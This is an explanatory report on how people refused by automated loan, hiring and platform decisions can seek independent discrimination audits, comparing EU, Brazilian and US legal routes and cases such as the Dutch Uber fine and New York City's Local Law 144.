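# Independent audits of automated decisions at the request of the people affected

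## What it means to ask for an audit of an automated decision

Banks, employers and public agencies now use software to decide many applications for loans, jobs and benefits. Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan on her bank's website and is refused within seconds. She has a steady salary and has never missed a payment, and last month the bank gave the same loan to a male colleague on similar pay. She wants to know whether the bank turned her down because she is a woman. One way to find out is an audit, in which someone independent examines the software, and perhaps her own case, and reports whether the bank broke the rules against discrimination.

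The software is an automated decision system, which makes or largely determines a decision about a person. The woman is the decision subject. The bank is the organisation, the body that uses the system to decide. If another company built the system, that company is the vendor. Sex, like race, age and disability, is a protected characteristic, a trait on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination. Her colleague may be a useful comparator, a person who is similar to her in the relevant respects but does not have the protected characteristic at issue.

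When a separate company supplies the automated assessment, the organisation that refuses someone may not know why. In an Austrian case that went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer meaningful information about how the assessment worked.

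### Explanation, review, audit and remedy

That customer wanted an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. The company might meet that standard by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but not by handing over the algorithm.

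The EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 86 of the Act lets a person ask the organisation what role a high-risk system played in a decision with serious effects on her, and what the main elements of that decision were. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. It is less clear whether the loan applicant can use the right yet. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which the site's amended timetable leaves unchanged. However, the timetable postpones to 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which systems in this class are high-risk.

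Even a good explanation may not answer her question. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, point out that explanation methods show how or why a system reached a result, while a person who contests a decision wants to know whether the organisation followed the relevant rules. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove mathematically that when an explanation conflicts with common sense, even where common sense is right, this establishes at most that the model errs on some cases similar to hers. For example, LIME, a method that estimates how each input raises or lowers the score for applications close to hers, might indicate that asking for a bigger loan would have improved her chances. That looks absurd and may well reveal a fault in the model, but the decision to refuse her can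 still be correct. Since most models err somewhere, the bank has little reason to reverse that decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision about a particular loan applicant. Equally good models might give different results for her, the bank might hold wrong data about her, or facts the system never considered might change the answer. Discrimination is not on the list because they judge a decision by the lender's own aims, chiefly whether the loan will be repaid. A system can predict repayment accurately and still discriminate unlawfully, so whether the decision was wrong and whether it was discriminatory need separate answers.

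A woman who asks for an audit of an automated decision might instead get a human review. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision under a contract or with her consent, she can give her point of view, contest the result, and demand that a member of staff reconsider it. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses credit on its website and lets the customer phone to ask for a person to check. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) stresses that the right covers only decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a clerk has real influence over the outcome. A reviewer who opens only her file will also see her salary and score, but not whether men with the same salary score higher.

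*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as an evaluation of performance against expected behaviour, so the auditor needs a standard before starting. It recommends asking whether a particular company violates a particular provision of discrimination law, rather than asking "Is there bias?" *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an audit should end in a determination that people can act on, such as pass or fail. By contrast, an impact assessment, which an organisation typically carries out on itself, can stay open-ended.

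Aler Tubella and colleagues would go further and have the organisation write its standard in a formal language in advance, so that a complaint becomes a request to check one decision against it. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa showed that its cheaper fare classes were about to sell out and that the price range of each class was comparable to earlier years, and the German competition authority cleared it. A computer can check both points once they are written as rules, provided someone kept records of the prices and sales. "Do not discriminate against women" is much harder to write as such a rule, and Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the method to work best where the regulation is very clear.

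Finally, she might get a remedy, which could be the loan, compensation, or a repair to the system so that the next woman isn't treated the same way. An audit produces a finding, but the bank, a regulator or a court still has to act on it. The bank can also quietly reverse the refusal without an audit, in which case she gets the loan but no answer to her questions about the refusal.

### Who carries out the audit, and what sets it off

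An audit is internal if the bank's own staff examine the system, commissioned if the bank or the vendor hires a consultancy to do it, and third-party if the examiner is independent of both companies. Not all writers use the terms this way. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies hired consultants as "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for bodies that have no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues report an older convention in which a second-party audit is one that a customer runs on its supplier, and a firm that the audited company chooses and pays can still count as a third party.

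The stricter usage serves the loan applicant better. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue controlled the audit's scope, handled all public communication about it and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Raji and colleagues conclude that when the audited company picks the auditor, pays for the audit and sets its scope and access, and little is required afterwards, a "third-party" audit may function no differently from an internal one.

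Journalists, academics and campaigners sometimes test systems without the company's cooperation. They are independent but usually lack the access that a formal audit requires, so *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* excludes their work from its definition. They have still found a great deal. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside project, Gender Shades, raised the issue, the systems were found to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

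The NIST episode also shows the weakness of a scheduled audit, one that takes place at fixed times whether or not anyone has complained: it covers only what its designers thought to measure. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, works on a schedule. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that could serve such an audit by processing a whole period's decisions in one batch and producing the group statistics that the law demands. Those statistics can show that women fare worse across thousands of applications. A rejected candidate who reads them learns nothing certain about her own. (The same software has a second mode, which checks each decision as the system makes it and sends suspicious rejections to a person before they become final.)

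A request-triggered audit starts because a decision subject asked for one. Complaints have long played a similar role in other fields. According to the survey by Raji and colleagues, US authorities inspect every nursing home on a recurring basis, but they audit clinical trials when someone complains and monitor drugs already on the market through a mixture of complaints and risk signals. In one analysis, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. However, residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad street conditions to their city, so a regulator that relied on complaints alone would miss some of the people with the worst problems.

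### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, for example if the bank's system takes points off an application because the applicant is a woman. US lawyers use the roughly equivalent term "disparate treatment".

Indirect discrimination, roughly "disparate impact" in the United States, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. If the system takes points off everyone who works part-time, men and women face the same rule, but more women are refused loans because of it, since more women work part-time. Part-time work is then a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode can about ethnic origin. The rule may still be lawful if the bank can justify it, for instance by showing that it predicts default and that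 no rule less harmful to women would suffice.

Whether a person suspects direct or indirect discrimination can determine whether she has a legal claim. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, changed the rules under the main federal statute on credit discrimination. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that it removed the "effects test", which covered neutral practices with unequal results, and declared that the statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's law firm note *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that indirect discrimination can still be challenged under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. The Fair Housing Act helps people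 who want a mortgage, but an American seeking an unsecured personal loan would have to rely on state law.

A person who brings a claim ordinarily has to prove it, but a refused applicant has almost none of the evidence. Under EU equality law, she only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the bank must then prove that there was none. The Court of Justice applied this reasoning to an opaque pay system in 1989, in a Danish dispute over pay at the manufacturer Danfoss. It held that if nobody outside management could tell how the employer set wages, and a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its practice was not discriminatory. Similarly, in US disparate-impact cases, the defendant must justify a practice once the claimant has shown its unequal effect. An audit can therefore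 help an applicant even if it does not prove discrimination, because a solid statistical disparity may be enough to require the bank to justify its practice.

### A framework that starts from the applicant's question

Most technical work on fair algorithms serves the people who build them. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas, 2025) reviews eleven methods that examine fairness using counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have produced a different decision. It lists only two of the methods as helpful to users or non-experts, and proposes a four-part framework for people affected by automated decisions.

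The first part is a tool that checks whether the prediction is fair. It sends many queries to the system, builds a parallel model that imitates it, and tests for bias. The applicant chooses the fairness measure and the attributes that describe the group she identifies with. For example, she may suspect bias against women over fifty when the bank may have tested for sex alone. However, the paper defines her group by attributes that the system already takes as inputs, so she may be unable to test for bias by ethnic origin or disability if the lender never asked about them.

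A second tool checks the fairness of the steps that the bank offers her for changing the decision, such as earning more or paying off a card before applying again. Researchers call these steps recourse. Recourse takes the refusal as given, whereas contestation means challenging the decision as wrong or unfair and getting an answer. Recourse can discriminate even where refusal rates look equal. If refused men typically needed another €100 of monthly income and refused women another €400, the women would find it harder to get the same loan.

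The third element is a contestation mechanism, which Suárez Ferreira and colleagues describe as a dialogue. The applicant makes an argument using the results of the two tools, and the system has to reply with a justification. She can challenge the decision itself, the use or omission of an input, the weight of an input, the fairness measure the bank chose, a different outcome in a similar case, or an internal rule that appears in the bank's reply. A justification has to do more than explain the refusal. If she lost points for part-time work, the bank would also have to defend counting part-time work against her. Few people could argue this way unaided, so the framework allows for a "ground generator", a tool that suggests grounds for the challenge.

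If the two sides still disagree, or if the dialogue exposes discrimination, the fourth part lets the loan applicant report the bank to a regulator and request an audit by an independent body that the regulator has designated. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues describe this as a last resort for someone who has already made up her mind about whether the decision was fair and now wants official validation and redress. That is hard to reconcile with another passage, where doubt about the bank's justification is enough for a request. The second account is more realistic, since the applicant wants an audit because she does not know whether the decision was fair.

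The framework asks a lot of the system:

- It must accept unlimited test applications with new data and return a decision on each.
- The organisation must disclose every attribute the system uses.
- Users must receive explanations, along with the smallest changes that would alter the decision.
- A redress mechanism must compensate people and correct the fault behind an unfair outcome.
- The organisation must disclose its fairness criteria and report how the system scores on them.

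The first demand will meet the most resistance, because anyone who can query a model without limit can copy it, and the first tool is designed to do so. Freiesleben and colleagues ask only for a right to try a limited set of relevant inputs. That would let the applicant find out whether a corrected salary figure changes her result, but it would probably not be enough to test for bias across a whole group.

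Suárez Ferreira and colleagues' proposal is conceptual. They built none of the tools and ran no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that a refused applicant could work through the four parts, or that a bank's answers would satisfy her. They acknowledge that non-experts may struggle with the measures, that definitions of fairness conflict, and that the design covers only fully automated decisions, not those in which a loan officer has a say.

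The paper says it is unclear who would make the first two tools, and suggests a body within the regulators. It says organisations must supply the contestation mechanism, but leaves open who should create the ground generator. For the audit channel, it proposes using the AI Act's notifying authorities and conformity assessment bodies. Under the definitions it cites, these institutions supervise and perform testing and certification, so handling a complaint from one refused borrower would be a new job for them.

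At a workshop in October 2025, Suárez-Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas presented a shorter version of *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, with the same four parts and the same demands on the system. The shorter version puts more weight on "epistemic rights", the rights to obtain, evaluate and challenge information that affects one's life, and omits the statements that responsibility is unclear. It still says that regulators should "ideally" build the first two tools, and still does not say who should build the ground generator.

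## Legal routes from a complaint to an audit

Several laws already let the loan applicant complain to a public body with the power to examine the bank's system, but in most cases officials decide whether her complaint leads to anything like an audit. Brazil's law fits her situation unusually well because it names audits for discrimination as a response when a company won't explain its decisions.

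### Brazil: an audit when the company pleads a trade secret

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, covers decisions based solely on automated processing, including those that set a person's credit profile. According to the English text in lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*, a person can request a review and clear information about the criteria behind the decision. The organisation may withhold commercial and industrial secrets, but if it does, the national data protection authority, the ANPD, "may perform audits to verify discriminatory aspects" of the processing.

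A bank's claim of trade secrecy, which would end the applicant's inquiry in most disputes, allows the ANPD to begin an audit here. An official could then check the scoring formula for bias without showing it to the applicant or the bank's competitors. But if the bank describes its criteria openly, this paragraph of the law gives the ANPD no grounds for an audit, even if the criteria are discriminatory.

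The word "may" also leaves the choice to the authority. The Portuguese text, as Schlottfeldt reproduces it, uses "poderá", which is just as permissive. Article 20 sets no deadline for an audit, doesn't list what the auditor can demand and doesn't entitle the applicant to a copy of the findings.

There is no sign that the ANPD has ever used the power. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reviews the authority's record from November 2020 to October 2026. In that period it opened 70 inspections and 36 sanction proceedings, and concluded eight of the proceedings. None of the cases he describes is an audit under Article 20. They concern, among other things, children's data on TikTok, a phone company that shared customer data with a credit bureau, and leaks of health records. Of the 36 sanction proceedings, 21 arose from a single exercise, in which the ANPD checked whether 56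 organisations had appointed a data protection officer and opened a contact channel, and some did not reply.

The rules for implementing Article 20 don't exist yet, though the ANPD (2025) accepted in a technical note that the law requires it to regulate the article. Furtado reports in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* that the note drew on 124 contributions from companies, campaigners, academics and public bodies. Machado and Vieira (2026) report in *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* that, on 30 June 2026, one set of rules, on people's data rights in general, existed as a draft, and the ANPD's board had not decided whether to put it out for public consultation. Staff were still writing a second set, on artificial intelligence.

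The ANPD's draft *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* schedules final approval of the general rules for early 2027. The review of automated decisions is a separate item, with an impact analysis and a consultation apparently planned for 2028 and no date for approval. That item lists procedure, human intervention and transparency as the main problems to solve, but not audits. Unless the general rules cover audits, Brazil could enter 2029 without rules on how a person requests one under Article 20.

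Article 20 does not require those rules to be in place before the ANPD uses its audit power, so the authority could use it now. Lack of staff was a good reason not to in 2021, when the ANPD had 50 people, but by October 2026 it had 412. Those staff also have more work, since the ANPD now enforces a new law on children's safety online and new duties for internet platforms, according to a second technical note (ANPD, 2026).

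### Complaints under the GDPR

In the EU, the applicant can complain to a data protection authority free of charge, and a non-profit organisation can do it for her. The GDPR requires the authority to handle her complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate", and inform her of the progress and the outcome. If she hears nothing for three months, she can go to court.

The authority can carry out a data protection audit, order the bank to hand over any information it needs, and obtain access to premises and equipment under national procedural law. But it chooses which of these powers to use, and it can close a case after an exchange of letters.

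Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union clarify what a complainant can require of a data protection authority. In 2023, in cases about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that national courts must be able to review an authority's decision on a complaint in full, not just check that the authority dealt with it. In 2024, in a case from the German state of Hesse, it held that an authority that finds a breach need not impose a fine or another corrective measure if none is necessary to remedy the breach. A complainant can therefore have a court review a cursory rejection, but neither ruling entitles her to an audit on request.

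Data protection authorities can act on discrimination when they choose to. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated how the tax administration handled childcare benefits and found that it had used applicants' nationality in a system that selected claims for closer checks. In 2020 the AP called this processing discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million. The GDPR's requirement that processing be fair gave the AP its legal basis.

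### The Uber drivers

A much larger Dutch case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the LDH added to the complaint in 2021. The complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, transfers of their data out of the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform.

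Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped the Uber drivers seek data about the decisions that affected their work.

Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" the Dutch data protection authority (AP) led the investigation and its French counterpart (CNIL) cooperated. Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* dates the start of the AP's investigation to April 2021. The law firm puts the number of drivers at 172, though the official figure is 171. The same complaint led to three fines, including €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

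The third fine, of €824,990,000, was for the automated decisions. The AP decided on it on 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, summarises the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, without human involvement, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out, and Uber had not told them enough about how these decisions worked. Uber has since stopped the practices.

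Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The size of the fine reflects the size of Uber more than the number of drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that it equals about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, where the legal maximum is 4%. The fine could still be reduced or annulled. Uber is also contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024, and according to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of all announced GDPR fines, by value, had been annulled or were under challenge.

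The AP found that Uber's software had made decisions that a person should have made or checked, and that drivers knew too little about these decisions. Both are breaches even if the software treats every driver identically, and the AP did not find that Uber had discriminated against anyone. If passengers gave lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, a rule that removes everyone below a certain rating would remove those drivers more often because of the passengers' prejudice, even if an employee approved each removal. To detect this, an investigator would have to compare deactivation rates between groups of drivers and check whether the ratings reflected the quality of the driving. The EDPB's summary contains no such comparison, so drivers who suspected racism in 2020 still have no answer.

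The CNIL informed the drivers of the outcome, and Uber changed its practices. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek damages for them. The decision on deactivations came six years after the complaint.

The Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023, according to EDPB statistics cited by PPC Land. An authority is probably more likely to take up a complaint from 171 people against a famous company, backed by an established organisation, than one from one person who was refused a loan.

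The rule behind the fine may also change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite the GDPR's article on automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could fully automate a decision in the permitted situations even if a human could have made it. A separate EU directive on platform work adds a right to human review for drivers and couriers. Countries had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026.

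### The EU's AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI systems on the market. For a bank's credit scoring, this will normally be the financial supervisor. A campaign group or a competitor could complain, as well as the person refused credit.

A person who complains under Article 85 of the EU AI Act has weaker rights than one who complains under the GDPR. The market surveillance authority must take the complaint "into account" in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate the person's case or tell them the result. The authority can examine the technical documentation, the data used to train and test the system and, as a last resort, the source code.

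Article 77 of the EU AI Act comes closer to an audit for discrimination, although the applicant can't invoke it. As adopted in 2024, it gives powers to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Such a body can first demand any documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system, if it needs this for its own work. If the documents don't show whether the system has violated fundamental rights, the body can send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, which must then organise a technical test of the system and involve the body closely.

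The second step is compulsory once a body asks for it, which is rare among these laws. This gives the applicant an indirect route to an audit. If she persuades an equality body to act and it finds the paperwork inconclusive, it can ask the supervisor to test the bank's software, and the supervisor must do so. She has no claim of her own at any stage. The Commission's November 2025 amendment package proposed lengthening this route slightly by having the equality body request documents from the market surveillance authority, which would obtain them from the company where necessary.

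Articles 77 and 85, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, apply from 2 August 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank need not have written the technical documentation that an equality body would ask to see under Article 77. A complaint under Article 85 has to allege a breach of the Act, and the most relevant duties don't yet bind the bank. For the next year, a refused borrower in the EU will do better with the GDPR or equality law.

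### Equality bodies

The applicant's complaint is about discrimination, and every EU country has at least one equality body that handles such complaints. Their powers have varied widely. Some investigate and issue rulings, while others mostly give advice.

A Finnish case shows the stronger kind applied to almost exactly her problem. In 2015 a man tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him automatically. Its scoring system used sex, age, first language and place of residence, but not his own finances. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the country's discrimination tribunal, where it emerged that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that this was direct discrimination and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000. His complaint revealed how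 the scoring worked and produced a finding about his own refusal, which the Uber drivers never got.

EU Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, both adopted in 2024, require countries to let equality bodies open an inquiry when they suspect discrimination, either after a complaint or on their own initiative. The bodies must have effective rights of access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination occurred, and must be able to record their assessment in an opinion or a decision. Each country chooses whether such decisions are binding, and may assign the inquiry to another competent authority.

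Countries had until 19 June 2026 to put the directives into national law. The directives set minimum standards and let each country choose whether its equality body issues an opinion or a binding decision, so an applicant still has to check her own country's statute. Even where a country has adopted the directives in full, the equality body may decline to inquire. EU law forbids sex and race discrimination in lending, but its rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment and training, so an applicant who suspects age discrimination in a loan decision depends on whatever protection her country has added.

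### Federal complaints in the United States

American law is more generous with investigations, at least on paper, and the applicant's rights depend on what she applied for.

A job applicant can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), usually within 180 days, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, the EEOC must notify the employer and "shall make an investigation". It can inspect and copy relevant evidence and issue subpoenas. It then tells the applicant whether it found reasonable cause to believe that discrimination took place. If it finds no reasonable cause, or takes too long, the applicant receives a notice that allows them to sue.

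US law says the EEOC "shall" investigate a discrimination charge, while Brazil's law says only that the regulator "may" audit an automated decision. In practice, though, the EEOC decides what counts as an investigation, and it can close a charge after reading the employer's written reply. Federal appeals courts have refused to let complainants sue the commission over how well it investigated.

A charge can still work when the evidence is simple. A woman applied to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, and its software rejected her at once. She applied again with the same details except for a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC alleged that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and in 2023 the company paid $365,000 to settle the case. Most refused applicants can't run this kind of test themselves, because the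 organisation will recognise a second application or because the suspected proxy is less obvious than a date of birth.

If the woman applied for a mortgage, she has the strongest claim in this comparison. Under the Fair Housing Act, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), or a state agency it has certified, must investigate her complaint, and must finish within 100 days unless that is impracticable. HUD must also write a final investigative report, which she can get on request once the investigation is over. However, the Act doesn't require the investigator to test the lender's software.

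A consumer with a complaint about an ordinary personal loan has much less recourse. She can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and sends her the company's answer. The CFPB may use complaints to decide which lenders to examine, but she has no right to an examination or to its results.

Since 2025 the federal government has also withdrawn from the cases where an audit would help most. On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported on an internal memo instructing EEOC staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. The CFPB's 2026 rule change followed the same policy.

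The retreat matters a great deal for automated decisions, because a system is far more likely to disadvantage women through a proxy than through an explicit penalty, and a proxy's effect shows up only when groups are compared. The statute still forbids disparate impact in employment, and a worker can still sue over it, but she must do so without the agency that could have obtained the employer's data for her.

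### The states' response

In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which states that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed, and that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable. Its examples include getting a loan and applying for a job. People who believe they have experienced discrimination can contact the civil rights office of their state's attorney general.

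According to a footnote on its first pages, the guidance creates no rights beyond existing law and does not limit the attorneys general's discretion over enforcement. A complaint to them is therefore a request they can decline, as it is with most of the other routes.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its automated underwriting for disparate impact, and that one input, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The company agreed to regular fair-lending tests of its models. Federal agencies now avoid such investigations, so a borrower's chance of benefiting from one depends on the strength of state law and the interest of the state's attorney general.

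### New York City's compulsory audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

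The audit calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, separately and in combination. An impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't require audits by age or disability, and it sets no ratio at which a tool fails, so an employer can publish a terrible result and go on using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. (It might well be breaking other laws.)

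A rejected candidate can't start a bias audit under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. She can ask what kind of data the tool collects about her and where it comes from, and she can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that an audit or a notice is missing. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Her complaint might push the employer to commission the missing audit, but not to examine her own application.

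Even this limited duty has produced few audits that anyone can read. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The city's rules cover only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer ignored the law, that it uses no such tool, or that its lawyers decided the tool falls outside the definition. Neither candidates nor researchers can tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues named "null compliance".

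New York City relied largely on complaints to find violations of its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city department enforcing the law received only two complaints about these tools in the period under review. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 number, three in four never reached the right place. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

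Two complaints in a city with millions of workers don't show that candidates were content, because a candidate can complain about a missing audit only if she knows that software screened her, that a law requires an audit, and that the law covers this employer's tool. Employers are supposed to notify her that software is used, but those who ignore the law don't. A system that relies on complaints therefore needs another way to discover violations, and the Comptroller's 17 cases suggest that a few days of competent searching would have found some.

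### A right to an audit, or a right to ask

None of these laws entitles a person who was refused to have an independent examiner test the system for discrimination and report the findings to her. The US housing and employment statutes come closest because they require an agency to investigate an individual complaint, and under the housing statute she can also read a report of the investigation. But the agency can meet this duty with interviews and documents, without testing the model. Under the GDPR, she can go to court to make the authority investigate her complaint, but the authority decides how deeply to investigate. Only a public body can use Article 77 of the AI Act to force a technical test. New York requires a yearly audit, but it covers groups rather than an individual's case.

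For the woman who was refused a bank loan, the best route in the EU is probably an equality body with investigative powers, alongside a GDPR complaint that a non-profit brings for several people. In the United States, it is her state's attorney general. She has a right to ask in each case, but what happens next depends on how persuasive her request is and how busy the office is.

| Route | Who may ask | Who decides whether to audit | Is an audit compulsory? | What the examiner may demand | What the person receives |
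|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | The decision subject, after the organisation withholds its criteria as a trade secret | ANPD | No; no known use | Article 20 doesn't specify | Nothing guaranteed from the audit |
| GDPR complaint | The decision subject, or a non-profit for her | Data protection authority | No, but it must investigate as far as appropriate | Any information it needs; access to premises and equipment | Progress and outcome; a court can review the decision |
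| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | Market surveillance authority | No | Documentation, data and, as a last resort, source code | Nothing guaranteed |
| AI Act, Article 77 | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | The public body, by a reasoned request | Yes, a technical test, once the body validly requests it | Documentation, then a test of the system | Nothing directly |
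| EU equality body | The decision subject; the body can also act on its own | Equality body or another authority the country chooses | No | Information needed to establish discrimination, under national law | Depends on the country: an opinion or a binding decision |
| US employment charge | The worker or job applicant | EEOC | Investigation yes under Title VII, software test no | Relevant evidence, by subpoena if necessary | A finding on reasonable cause, or notice that she can sue |
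| US housing complaint | The mortgage or housing applicant | HUD or a certified state agency | Investigation yes, software test no | Relevant evidence, by subpoena if necessary | The final investigative report, on request |
| US state attorney general | Anyone who believes she experienced discrimination | Attorney general | No | Depends on state law | Nothing guaranteed; sometimes a share of a settlement |
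| New York City, Local Law 144 | Nobody needs to ask; candidates can report a missing audit | The law sets a yearly schedule | Yes, for tools that the law covers | Data for the impact ratios | A public summary about groups |

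## What help people need to make a request, and who should provide it

The loan applicant can use these routes only if she sends the right office a complaint that it will take seriously. She first has to find out that software made the decision, get reasons for it, recognise a possible ground of discrimination in those reasons and state it. She could drop out at any of these steps.

### Where people drop out

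A refusal within seconds strongly suggests that software made the decision, but a job applicant rejected after three weeks has no such clue. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, point out that people need to know both that a decision has happened and that they can contest it. They cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that US states using algorithms had failed to inform people of either.

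If she does get reasons, they may discourage her from requesting an audit. Suppose the bank writes, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with another €200 of monthly income. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that several such statements can be true at once. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. Advice on how to succeed next time has to mention things a person can change, whereas evidence of discrimination mostly concerns things she can't. A company that chooses which statement to send can choose the harmless one, a practice known as "explanation hacking". The applicant then gives up because the reason in the letter is accurate and looks fair.

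Discrimination is also hard to see from a single case. The woman in our example has a male colleague on similar pay who got the same loan, but most people don't know of anyone similar whose result they can compare with their own.

People who do decide to complain may not find out how. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey about content removal in which 230 of 519 social media users had appealed. Many of them had trouble with the process, often because the platform didn't explain how to start an appeal, and some complained that they never got an answer. New York's 311 line handled the test calls about hiring tools no better.

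Nobody seems to have counted how many refused borrowers drop out at each point. The best figures on a similar problem come from American health insurance. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, people with plans from the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, though insurers reversed about 44% of the denials they appealed. Many of the denials that people didn't appeal were presumably correct, or too small to bother with. Still, these patients knew about the denial and had a right to appeal it, and a rejected job applicant can't count on either.

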